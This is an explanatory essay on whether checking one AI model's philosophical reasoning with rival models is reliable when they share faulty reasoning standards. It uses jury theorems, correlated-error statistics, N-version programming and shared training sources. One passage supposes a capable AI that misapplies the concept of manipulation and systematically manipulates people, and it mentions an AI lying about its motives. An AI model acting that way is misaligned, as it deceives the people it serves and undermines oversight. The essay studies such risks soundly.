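# Shared errors of philosophical method in AI models from different developers

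## What is an error of philosophical method, and why check one AI with another?

Large language models are AI systems that produce text, and a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable ones. People ask these models factual questions, and also whether arguments are any good, including arguments about ethics, consciousness or rational choice. Every model makes mistakes, so it seems sensible to check one model's answer with a second model from a different company. In philosophy, this check can fail if both models evaluate arguments by the same mistaken rule, because the second model will miss the first one's mistake and the user will take their agreement for confirmation.

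Philosophical method means the ways people settle questions that have no agreed test. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, has written about the subject since 2010. His *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) describes philosophy as what people do with confusing questions when they have no established way of answering them. Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) describes the practice in more detail. A philosopher proposes a principle, such as that the right act is the one that produces the most net pleasure, and tests it on particular cases. When the principle conflicts with an intuition about a case, the philosopher has to revise the principle or give up the intuition. Intuitions carry weight, but a good enough principle can overturn some of them, and simplicity counts in a principle's favour. The goal is reflective equilibrium,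 in which principles and judgments about cases fit together as well as the thinker can make them.

A reasoning standard is a rule, stated or implicit, for what counts as a good argument, and a method error is a faulty reasoning standard. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), the pseudonymous essayist Bentham's Bulldog lists several standards on which AI systems might differ: how much weight to give intuitions, whether intuitions about single cases outrank intuitions about general principles, and how to trade fit with the data against simplicity. Most people would struggle to say where they stand on any of these.

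### Three ways to go wrong

Carlsmith gives the use of pigs in medical experiments as an example of a moral question on which existing practice offers no clear guidance. Suppose someone gives a model the following argument. Painful experiments on human infants are wrong because of the suffering they cause, and suffering is equally bad in any species. Pigs can suffer as infants do. So painful experiments on pigs are wrong too, even when patients would benefit. The model rejects the argument on the grounds that its conclusion is so counterintuitive that one of the premises must be false, but it does not identify which one.

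Whether that is good reasoning depends on how strong the intuition is as evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the premises alone make the conclusion 80 per cent likely, which is odds of 4 to 1 in its favour. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the strength of the intuition against the conclusion is how many times likelier people would be to have it if the conclusion were false than if it were true.

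new odds = old odds ÷ ratio

Suppose the right ratio is 2, because people who have always benefited from animal experiments would probably find them acceptable either way. The odds of the conclusion then fall from 4:1 to 4:2, which still makes it 67 per cent likely. A model that in effect applies a ratio of 20 gets odds of 4:20, or about 17 per cent, and rejects the argument.

A wrong verdict is a false answer, such as "the experiments are permissible" when they are not. A model can reach one through reasonable thinking, for example if it uses a sound ratio of 2 but has false information about what pigs can feel. A slip is a failure to apply a sound standard, as when the model uses 2 but inverts the fraction and reports odds of 1 to 2 against the conclusion. On another run it might well get the calculation right.

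The model that uses 20 read the premises and did the division correctly, but its standard is faulty. That standard will bias how it judges every later argument with a surprising conclusion, on any subject. It will also produce many correct verdicts, since many arguments for bizarre conclusions are bad, and these successes make the fault harder to notice.

Carlsmith leaves open that there may be no objectively right way to do philosophy, at least in ethics, and so aims for "human-like" philosophy, the kind that humans would endorse on reflection. This target is also unclear. In the discussion under Dai's *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), a commenter with a philosophy degree observed that followers of Jacques Derrida and analytic philosophers dismiss each other's work as bad philosophy, or as no philosophy at all, and that each side would want a superhuman AI philosopher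 to belong to its own camp. An error of method can therefore mean a standard that leads away from the truth, or a standard that the people concerned would drop if they thought it through. The ratio of 20 could be an error in both senses, and two models can share it in both, so shared errors are a problem whether or not there is an objectively right way to do philosophy.

### A second opinion from another model

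Developers train these models in two broad stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of text. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model answers, using example answers, ratings or written principles. The rater pool consists of the people whose judgments feed into post-training and, increasingly, the AI models that judge in their place. A model family is the set of models from one developer that share training data, methods or ancestry. Rival families may have much in common at each stage, but cross-checking them is appealing because they are separate products.

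Cross-checking means having a second model, or a person, assess the first model's answer or argument. A second model costs much less than a philosopher's time, replies quickly, and can work through thousands of arguments without a break. A model from another family also has no particular reason to repeat the first model's mistake, whether that was inverting a fraction, skipping a premise, or following a family quirk such as siding with whatever view the user seems to hold. It can expose an error of method too, if only one family makes that error. For example, a reviewer that used a ratio of 2 in the pig argument would get 67 per cent instead of 17, and the difference would show a human reader exactly where to look.

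Suppose the reviewer also uses the ratio of 20 and is told to look for flaws in the first model's answer. It finds that the first model read the premises correctly and that the conclusion follows, and it recalculates the odds as 4 to 20. It may add that the argument conflicts with a widely held moral judgment, which is a good reason for suspicion. Most of this review is thorough, but it repeats the first model's error by using the same ratio. To test that ratio, the reviewer would have to examine where the intuition comes from and whether people would have it even if it were mistaken. A reviewer that already treats such intuitions as nearly decisive has little reason to do so.

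Stricter instructions may not help much. Bentham's Bulldog proposes that philosophers who grade AI systems should mark the quality of the reasoning and ignore, as far as they can, whether they agree with the answer. This is a sensible guard against favouring particular verdicts, but it doesn't correct errors of method, because graders still judge reasoning by their own standards. A grader with the ratio of 20 would take points off an answer that still took the pig argument seriously, saying it was too credulous about a strange conclusion.

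### Why nothing flags the error

Two programmers who share a misunderstanding of how to sort a list may approve each other's code. But when someone runs the program, the numbers come out in the wrong order and expose the misunderstanding.

Forecasting also allows errors of method to be corrected, but more slowly. A forecaster who starts each question at even odds and treats a strong gut feeling as 20-to-1 evidence expects to be right about 95 times in 100. If the record shows 67, the gut feeling was worth about 2 to 1, and the forecaster can give it less weight. The pig argument needs the same correction, but it can't be made because there is no record of resolved moral questions to show how often a strong intuition against a conclusion turned out to be right.

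Carlsmith makes a similar distinction. He notes that other kinds of research are also hard to test, such as predictions about the distant effects of AI or arguments that a new system is safe. In those cases, the evidence is only hard to get at the time, and researchers can use substitutes such as shorter-range forecasts, predictions from years ago, or safety arguments for systems with less at stake. Philosophers, especially in ethics, never get this kind of empirical feedback. They can observe how opinion shifts and settles over decades, but this doesn't establish whether the settled opinion is right.

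Mathematics also does without experiments, but it has proofs. Dai's main contrast is that a proof can end any mathematical debate after perhaps a couple of rounds of finding and fixing flaws, whereas there may be no fixed number of rounds that is enough to settle every philosophical debate. He compares philosophy to a General Turing Machine, an idealised computer described by Jürgen Schmidhuber that can go back and edit its own output. The machine has solved a problem once it stops editing and the final output is correct, but an observer looking at the output at any given moment cannot tell whether more edits are coming. Similarly, when two models run out of objections to each other, an observer cannot tell from their silence whether they have settled the question or are both stuck.

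Even when an outcome is known, it may not settle a philosophical dispute. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box that holds a sure $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put a large sum in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. Players who take only the closed box win more on average, but some philosophers defend taking both. In the comments on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026), one reader offered this as a case of people keeping a wrong answer because no real-world result corrects them. Another replied that the average winnings are more or less written into the puzzle, so anyone surprised by the defenders has probably misunderstood them. Both readers accept the payoffs but disagree about the standard of reasoning, specifically whether the payoffs measure rationality,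 and more rounds of the game would not resolve that.

Only the grader of the answer could still catch the error. A grader who holds the standard that is in doubt will miss it and give full marks to the model that rejected the pig argument. A developer who looks at those marks will conclude that the model is good at philosophy.

### Where the worry comes from

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how it works. Dai has been an especially persistent advocate for it in discussions of AI. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he describes how he came to the subject from the philosophy of science, by way of probability theory and decision theory, and is puzzled that almost nobody else had become interested in it. He worries that AI systems will come to act on answers to philosophical questions, and that they may become competent in science and engineering without becoming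 competent in philosophy at the same time.

Dai's 2019 post gives a reason to expect a gap. It divides philosophical reasoning into three parts: proposing new ideas and arguments, evaluating existing ones, and updating some hidden state that changes how the person does both. Evaluation looks like the easiest part for a machine to learn. Proposing has little training data, and the hidden state leaves no direct trace that a machine could learn from. But Dai sees no grounds for confidence that one can safely leave those two parts out by training an evaluator and searching for the arguments it scores highest. An AI reviewer of arguments is an evaluator of this kind. A human philosopher who read many arguments like the one about pigs might slowly come to trust the contrary intuition less, but a model that had learned only how people evaluate arguments at present would not change in a similar way.

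Five years later Dai compared the problem to drawing hands, which image generators of the time often gave four or six fingers. He argued that good training examples of philosophy are scarce, as those of hands were, and that they sit among a lot of unhelpful text labeled philosophy. Philosophy is also harder to fix, because nobody can quickly produce more high-quality examples, state the principles behind them, or easily tell how well a model is doing, whereas anyone can photograph more hands, anatomists understand them, and a child can spot a bad one. In the comments Dai also worried that models could seem to improve at philosophy without improving enough, and so win trust that would be hard to withdraw.

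A reader suggested cross-checking early in these exchanges, in a comment on the 2019 post. The proposal was to build a variety of increasingly good models of philosophical reasoning, compare them with one another and with human reasoning set aside for the purpose, and act on answers that were acceptable under most of the models. Dai granted that this could lead to good outcomes but thought it much riskier than the approaches he preferred. He wrote that people could easily miss an error because they didn't know to test for it, and that the models might fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody had noticed yet.

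Bradford Saad, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, also works on the risk that future AI agents will cause catastrophes through philosophical errors, as he says in AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, a contest he helped judge. Carlsmith gives an example of how such errors could cause harm. A highly capable AI that wants to avoid manipulating people would constantly face cases that ordinary ideas of manipulation do not cover. It often could not ask a human, because the human might not understand the case or because the AI's framing of the question would itself influence the answer. If it extended the concept badly, it could end up systematically manipulating people. But Carlsmith adds that people often get philosophical questions wrong without catastrophe, and that an AI does not need subtle philosophy to recognise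 the most dangerous things it could do, such as killing everyone or lying about its motives.

### The view that general ability is enough

Timothy Williamson, formerly Wykeham Professor of Logic at Oxford, holds that philosophy is a science like any other. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* reconstructs his position as the view that philosophy is a non-natural science, like mathematics, and differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other. Its methods overlap with theirs, and it advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers rather than depending on rare visionaries. Williamson usually defends this view by arguing that each supposed difference misdescribes philosophy, misdescribes the sciences, or is minor. The post infers that AI systems that can automate the sciences should also be able to automate philosophy, with many copies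 working on subproblems in parallel. It still sides with Dai, though without much confidence. A reply to the post gives one reason for doing so, which is that philosophy has no formal account comparable to those of mathematics and science, imperfect as they are. Mathematics has logic and set theory, and science has Solomonoff induction, an idealised rule for predicting from data that favours simpler explanations.

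Bentham's Bulldog is similarly optimistic, and argues by analogy with evolution. Natural selection did not select for solving Newcomb's problem, but it produced a general capacity to reason, which also led to philosophical knowledge. Training for general intelligence might have the same side effect, especially if developers also aim directly at good philosophy and rely on the points where different models converge. The essay gives a perhaps 60 per cent chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, and ranks current models above most undergraduates and below doctoral students. Carlsmith also expects sufficiently advanced systems to have the capability by default, since they would know very well how humans extend their concepts. He thinks the harder problem is getting a system that can reason in that way to actually do so.

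The evolutionary argument depends on the assumption that humans have got a fair amount of philosophy right, but the only evidence for that comes from human judgment, applied by human standards. Bentham's Bulldog partly answers this worry by pointing out that people surely know some things they can't check, such as that stars continue to exist after they recede from view. This is persuasive for easy cases, but it helps less in deciding how much weight to give an intuition about pigs, because the people whose knowledge is supposed to reassure us disagree about that.

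The essay also concedes that reflection may only make a system's views more coherent, without correcting wrong starting points. In the pig example, greater ability would surely remove the upside-down fraction. A very able model with a ratio of 20 would divide correctly every time, apply the ratio consistently across thousands of arguments, and defend it well when challenged. Two such models would have fewer slips to catch in each other's work, and more of their remaining faults would be shared. The main dispute is whether greater ability would also bring the ratio down towards 2. On the general question of whether superintelligence brings philosophical skill, Bentham's Bulldog finds either answer plausible.

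## How much does agreement count when the checkers share a source of error?

Suppose a user shows the pig argument to five models from five developers, and all five reject it. Suppose also that each model is right about such questions four times in five. Their agreement is overwhelming evidence if their errors are independent, but it is weaker evidence the more they tend to go wrong on the same questions. The mathematics for working out how much weaker was first developed to study juries.

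### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem about groups that decide a yes-or-no question by majority vote. He assumed that every voter has the same probability, above one half, of choosing the right answer, and that voters err independently. Under these assumptions, among groups of odd size, which cannot tie, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. When each voter is right 80 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6 per cent of the time and a majority of five 94.2 per cent. When voters are right less than half the time, adding more makes the majority less likely to be right, so a single voter does best.

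The theorem requires the models' answers to be independent only given the truth. Among questions whose right answer is yes, learning that one model answered yes must not change the probability that another did, and likewise for questions whose right answer is no. Two good models can meet this condition and still often give the same answer, simply because both are often right. The philosopher Zach Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence* (2019) that two thinkers who are each right five times in six must agree at least two-thirds of the time.

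If the models' errors are independent, each yes multiplies the odds that yes is correct. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time is four times as likely to answer yes when yes is correct as when it isn't, so its yes multiplies the odds by four. If yes and no start out equally likely, five such models that all answer yes bring the odds to 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 1,024 to 1, a probability of about 0.999.

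The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls both of Condorcet's conclusions controversial, and some later theorems support rival conclusions, such as that a small group can be the best. Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that a majority can still do better than a single voter when votes are correlated, if the average correlation is low enough. His result supports majority voting in many cases, but it does not identify the source of the correlation.

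In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List examine why jurors' votes may not be independent. Condorcet's independence assumption holds only if the fact of guilt or innocence is the last common cause of the votes. In a courtroom, a body of evidence that every juror sees usually comes between the fact and the votes. If that evidence is misleading, a thousand extra jurors will see the same misleading evidence. In *Independent opinions*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) extend the analysis to networks of causes and distinguish four notions of independence, whose suitability depends on circumstances such as whether people share evidence. Common causes of votes need not be evidence; a reasoning standard that several models picked up from the same text would also be one.

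### When one standard can mislead every model

An invented example shows how much a common cause can matter. Suppose that on one question in ten, the standard the models share leads them all to the wrong answer. On the other nine, each model is right with probability 8/9, independently of the other models. Each model is then still right 80 per cent of the time, since 9/10 × 8/9 = 8/10. A developer who tested the models one at a time could not distinguish this situation from one in which their errors are independent.

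Now suppose that yes and no were equally likely beforehand and that *n* models all give the same answer. There are three ways this could have come about. The standard may have been harmless and all *n* models right, which has probability 0.9 × (8/9)ⁿ. It may have been harmless while all *n* models slipped, which has probability 0.9 × (1/9)ⁿ. Or it may have misled them all, which has probability 0.1 however many models there are. The probability that the unanimous answer is right is the share of the total that comes from the models being right:

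0.9 × (8/9)ⁿ ÷ [0.9 × (8/9)ⁿ + 0.9 × (1/9)ⁿ + 0.1]

For two models, the three terms are 0.711, 0.011 and 0.1. The answer is therefore right with probability 0.711 ÷ 0.822, or 0.865.

| Models, all agreeing | Probability of being right, independent errors | Probability of being right, shared standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.865 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.833 |
| 10 | 0.999999 | 0.735 |
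| 20 | above 0.999999 | 0.460 |

Confidence in a unanimous answer is highest when two models agree and falls as more are added. With nineteen or more, the answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

Each extra model that agrees multiplies the term for honest success by 8/9 and the term for coincidental slips by 1/9, and leaves the 0.1 for the misleading standard unchanged. Going from one model to two is worthwhile because it cuts the chance of coincidental slips from 0.1 to about 0.01. After that, few slips remain to rule out, but the term for honest success keeps shrinking. Ten competent models that err independently one time in nine should all be right only about 31 per cent of the time, whereas ten models with a misleading standard agree every time. So when ten models agree, the probability that the standard has misled them rises from 10 per cent to about 27 per cent.

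The calculation is different for a user who decides in advance to go with the majority, because this user also benefits when the vote is split. With five models, the majority is right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for one model, as one would expect from Ladha's result. With thousands of models, the majority is almost always right when the standard is harmless and almost always wrong when it isn't, so its accuracy approaches 90 per cent but can't exceed it. To do better, someone would have to change the standard in at least some of the models.

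The example also shows why Condorcet's theorem is hard to repair by redefining independence. In the slides for *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich requires votes to be independent given the decision problem, meaning all the common causes that bear on the votes. The models meet this condition, since they err independently once it is settled whether the standard misleads. But on the questions where it misleads, each model's accuracy is zero, so Condorcet's other assumption, that voters are competent, fails. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* (2016) that independence and competence are generally in tension in this way, and they criticise the conclusion that huge groups are infallible.

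### Why unanimity can be a bad sign

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in police line-ups. They took error rates from an experiment in which people watched a staged crime and tried to pick out the culprit. When the culprit was in the line-up, witnesses missed him or her 48 per cent of the time, and the researchers estimated that a witness would pick an innocent suspect about 13 per cent of the time. They assumed that one line-up in a hundred is biased, for example because only the suspect fits the description, and that a witness at a biased line-up picks the suspect 90 per cent of the time, guilty or not.

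If the probability of guilt starts at 50 per cent, it peaks below 95 per cent after three unanimous witnesses and falls to about 52 per cent after thirteen. Even when only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten matching identifications are weaker evidence than three. A rare bias can have this effect if it makes a long run of agreement much more likely than it would be among honest witnesses with ordinary memories.

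Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, a court that had 23 judges for most capital cases, acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to condemn. The researchers concede that their curves for the court are unlikely to be exactly right, partly because judges talk to each other, but they think the rule has a sound statistical basis. They also describe a computing case that resembles the ceiling of 0.90. A standard test for prime numbers wrongly passes a non-prime at most a quarter of the time, so repeating it should make mistakes extremely rare. But a memory fault can make the program accept every number, and repeating the test doesn't make that fault less likely.

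Their biased line-up produces identifications whether or not the suspect is guilty, so overwhelming agreement takes the probability back towards the initial 50 per cent. The misleading standard always produces the wrong answer, so overwhelming agreement takes the probability towards zero instead. Which of the two better describes a real error of method varies from case to case. A habit of giving intuitions too much weight would produce right answers where the intuition is right and wrong answers where it is wrong.

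The result also depends on how consistently a bad standard misleads the models. If it misleads each model with probability 0.95 rather than always, ten unanimous models are right with probability 0.82. If nine agree and one dissents, the nine are right with probability 0.92, because a split vote is more typical of models making ordinary, independent mistakes. If the bad standard misleads each model with probability 0.8, ten unanimous models are right with probability 0.96, and further agreement keeps raising that figure. Further agreement eventually lowers the probability that the answer is right only if the bad standard misleads each model more than 8/9 of the time, because 8/9 is each model's accuracy when the standard is harmless, and above that rate the bad standard produces agreement more reliably than sound reasoning does.

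The table shows that how much agreement between AI models is worth depends on how likely the models are to share a failure and how uniform that failure is. Neither can be measured by testing each model's accuracy separately. The table is not a reason to distrust agreement between models in general.

### How many independent checkers is a group worth?

It is often useful to express dependence as a single number. The effective number of checkers is how many independent checkers would carry as much information as a given correlated group:

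effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the actual number of checkers and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between the errors of two checkers. One calculates it by scoring each checker 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then correlating the scores over many questions. If errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the *n* checkers count as *n* independent checkers, but if the checkers are always wrong on exactly the same questions, ρ is 1 and they count as one.

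The formula for the effective number of scores comes from how much less an average varies as more scores go into it. If *n* scores are independent, the variance (a measure of random scatter) of their average is 1/*n* times that of a single score. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n* times that of a single score. The effective number is how many independent scores would give an average with the same variance.

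Five checkers with ρ = 0.6 count as 5 ÷ 3.4, or about 1.5, independent checkers. Twenty count as about 1.6. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, here about 1.7, so any number of checkers with this correlation counts for less than two independent ones.

In the example of the misleading standard, the probability that two models are both wrong is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/81, or 0.111. If their errors were independent, it would be 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is therefore 4/9, so five models count as 1.8 independent ones, ten count as 2, and any larger number counts as less than 2.25.

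However, the effective number can't be used to calculate how likely a unanimous vote is to be right. Two independent models that agree are right with probability 0.941, but when the ten models with an effective number of two all agree, they are right with probability only 0.735. The average correlation between pairs doesn't show whether the errors are many small overlaps or a rare failure of the whole group, and that difference matters a great deal after a unanimous vote. The formula is still a reasonable guide to how quickly extra checkers stop helping.

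Estimating ρ also requires knowing which answers were wrong, so researchers can do it for language models only on questions with known answers.

### Programs written separately

Software engineers had reason to test the assumption of independence directly. In N-version programming, separate programmers write versions of a program from the same specification, and the system runs them all and uses the majority's output. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signals and traffic control around Gothenburg and turned the lights red whenever the programs disagreed. The method was too expensive for most uses, but according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have begun experimenting with it again now that language models write programs cheaply.

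John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, but they could consult any reference books. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests before it entered the experiment.

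Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a 28th version, the "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests. Six of the 27 never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99 per cent of cases. But on 1,255 cases two or more programs failed together, and on two of those cases eight did. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 cases.

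The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so they weren't just bad habits shared by students at one of them. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in pure mathematics but can fail when a computer rounds its numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, several programmers forgot one of the two arrangements in which they do. The programmer with the most experience of this kind of software produced several faults that other programs also had. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that shared faults may reflect typical human misconceptions that ordinary testing doesn't easily reveal.

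Critics, led by Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, an early proponent of the method, blamed a casual programming process for the shared failures. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' published experiments, and that a NASA-led study of 20 programs had also found that failures were not independent. They had never claimed that the method was useless, and it helped in their experiment. A single version failed on average 700 times in a million cases, while systems of three versions that voted on the answer failed 40 times. But their failure counts imply that these systems would have failed only about once in a million cases if the versions had failed independently.

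This evidence comes from 27 short programs written by people, and Knight and Leveson were unsure whether it extends to other software. It does show that working separately, at different institutions, is not enough to make errors independent. They also note that a fault common to all 28 versions, including the gold program, would have gone unnoticed. Such a fault was very unlikely in their experiment and could only have strengthened their conclusion. The risk of missing a shared error is much greater in philosophy, which has no gold program.

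### Does a dependent opinion count for anything?

Philosophers have debated how much dependent opinions count in human testimony, usually in cases where people copy each other. Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), asks whether a layperson should side with the larger group when experts disagree. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. He argues that a thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, and that hearing a rumour a fourth time adds nothing if the person repeating it merely picked it up as the others did.

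His argument uses Bayes' rule. When expert X has already endorsed a claim, the effect of learning that Y endorses it too is to multiply the odds by

probability that Y agrees with X when X is right ÷ probability that Y agrees with X when X is wrong

If Y follows X blindly, Y agrees whether X is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The ratio is also 1 if Y follows X 80 per cent of the time, whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X's true beliefs than with X's false ones. This could happen if Y looked at the matter separately, or heard X's reasons and considered objections that X had missed.

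The models with the misleading standard don't quite fit either description. The second model agrees with the first 89 per cent of the time when the first is right and 56 per cent of the time when it is wrong, so its agreement multiplies the odds that the first is right by 1.6. An independent model's agreement would multiply them by 4. Although the third model copies nobody, its agreement multiplies the odds by about 0.98, slightly less than the factor of 1 for a blind follower.

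In *When experts disagree*, David Coady (2007) argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general, that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption, and that the examples of the guru and the rumour are less convincing than they look. He gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. But he also thinks Goldman's view is partly right, and explains why using the economics of information cascades, in which people who decide one after another follow earlier decisions and ignore their own information.

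Jennifer Lackey goes further. She argues that no sense of "dependent" makes it true that a dependent opinion from an equally capable person adds nothing. Barnett explains her argument with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad checked Beth's reasoning first, his agreement is some evidence that the reasoning is good. If he only checked that Beth was generally reliable, his agreement is evidence of her reliability. If he copied blindly, his agreement adds nothing, but Lackey attributes this to his irrationality, which means that he was never Beth's equal as a judge of the question. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a survey of the debate by Alves and Posselt, adds a case of partial dependence in which two experts separately base the same conclusion on the same new book. Because each brings expertise to the reading, hearing from both is better than hearing from one.

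A second model's agreement can count as evidence even if it trained on text similar to the first's. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, and Chad finds half of her mistakes and never objects to a correct answer. If Chad agrees with her, the probability that Beth is right rises from 83 to 91 per cent. A model that reviews another's argument can catch slips in the same way.

Barnett accepts much of this but still thinks that some agreement is worthless, even between equally rational people who have never met. In his example, millions of people judge a chicken's sex by its strut, a method that is right 90 per cent of the time and that, by stipulation, nobody can misapply. One person judges by head movements instead, which is also right 90 per cent of the time. The millions say the chicken is male, and the one person says it is female. Barnett argues that an onlooker should regard the two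 answers as equally likely, because the millions were bound to agree with each other once they all used the same method without error. More generally, he thinks a second opinion adds nothing if someone who knew the first could have predicted it with certainty, whether or not either person influenced the other.

The chicken-sexers are a closer match for rival AI models than the guru is. Two developers' models can share a reasoning standard even if neither developer copied the other, just as the chicken-sexers may each have discovered the strut method alone. If the models in the worked example never slipped, an answer would have a 90 per cent chance of being right whether one model gave it or a million agreed on it. Real models do slip, so Lackey's point applies to them up to a limit. In the example, half of a model's wrong answers are slips and half come from the shared standard. A reviewer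 that caught all the slips but none of the method errors would raise confidence in an answer it approved from 80 to 89 per cent, and more reviewers like it would add nothing.

A user who doesn't know how the models are related still has to make some assumption about whether their opinions are independent. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, people should treat experts' opinions as independent and count how many experts hold each view. Goldman rejects this default because the same third parties so often influence experts in a field, directly or indirectly. He is especially concerned about biases that affect a whole discipline, since a layperson who asks another expert, or asks who the best experts are, will get answers with the same bias. Counting opinions doesn't distinguish agreement caused by a shared bias from agreement among people who reached the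 truth separately.

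## Why might models from rival developers reason by the same standards?

Goldman's worry about shared third parties also applies to AI developers. Developers train on much of the same public text, buy human judgments from some of the same companies, and learn from one another's models. Any of these could give rival models the same facts or prose style, but to share an error of method, the models must share a standard of reasoning. Nobody outside the developers can watch the whole process, so the case for each cause rests partly on documentation and partly on inference.

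### The same public text

Two models that learn from the same text could acquire the same standards of reasoning, even if no writer ever stated those standards. Suppose that writers who present an argument for a repugnant conclusion usually go on to dismiss it. To predict their text well, a model has to learn in pretraining how readily people dismiss such arguments, and it could acquire the same tendency. Most of the writers need not be philosophers, since people also argue in newspaper columns, forum threads and student essays.

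Some early models had sources in common. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 and Meta's 2023 paper on the first LLaMA both list filtered text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, along with Wikipedia and collections of books. The leading developers disclose much less about their recent models. California now requires them to summarise their training data, but according to *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a review of the first disclosures by the law firm Goodwin, OpenAI and Anthropic name no specific datasets and give only broad categories, such as public information, data from partners and data from users. When Tech Policy Press published *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, OpenAI, Google and xAI had also failed to publish the summaries that EU law requires. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score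 for openness fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year, though new indicators and newly included companies may account for part of the fall. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

Calculating the exact overlap between two current models' training text would require a list of each model's documents. The developers' disclosures contain no such lists, so any percentage without a primary source is a guess. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* explains that laboratories gather ten to twenty times more data than they use and filter out the rest. Two developers who start from the same web pages could therefore end up with different text, or with very similar text if both filters favour writing that resembles an encyclopedia.

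Good philosophy is probably a tiny part of what remains. Some invented numbers illustrate Dai's point about its scarcity. If 200,000 good books and articles of philosophy existed in digital form, with 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in each, they would total 5 billion tokens, or one part in 2,000 of a pretraining set of 10 trillion. A developer could repeat these texts to give them more weight, but the public cannot tell whether any developer does.

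The evidence that English sources dominate is stronger for facts than for philosophy. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, gave 27 models from four families writing tasks on 155 topics and split the responses into 70 million separate claims. On topics specific to one country, what the models wrote from memory matched English Wikipedia better than Wikipedia in the local language. Every model produced a narrower range of claims than the top 40 pages of a Google search, although the range had widened considerably over three years. But a model could take its facts about a country's history from English sources and still weigh arguments differently from its rivals.

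Academic philosophy in English is mostly analytic philosophy, in which philosophers value explicit argument and test general principles against particular cases. If English dominates the philosophical part of the training text as it dominates the rest, models will have been trained on far more examples of the method of counterexamples than of, say, classical Chinese commentary or French phenomenology. That seems likely, but it is an inference from the dominance of English in training text overall, and nobody has published a count for philosophy.

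Pretraining alone probably doesn't determine which standard a model uses. A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives. When asked to complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, one large Llama model named George W. Bush and then went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Such a model might continue a passage of Derrida in his style and a utilitarian pamphlet in its author's style. Pretraining on shared text would therefore give rival models similar ways to argue, and each developer's later choices would determine which ones users usually see.

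### The people who judge the answers

Developers buy much of the human judgment for post-training from outside companies, some of which serve several developers. Scale AI's customers have included OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, according to Nieman Lab. Its Outlier platform pays people by the hour to write test prompts and grade outputs. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Scale AI's competitor Mercor works for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. About 91 per cent of Mercor's $614 million revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build large general-purpose models.

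Two developers can use the same vendor without sharing raters or data, because the vendor can staff each contract separately. But vendors also sell finished products to more than one developer. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes one such product, the training environment, which is a simulated workplace where a model practises a task and is rewarded for doing it well. Vendors often hire experts to write the rubric used to judge the model's work. Chinese laboratories have reportedly bought exactly the same products as OpenAI and Anthropic. A second sale costs the vendor almost nothing, and a product loses value as models improve, so the vendor has a strong incentive to sell it widely and soon.

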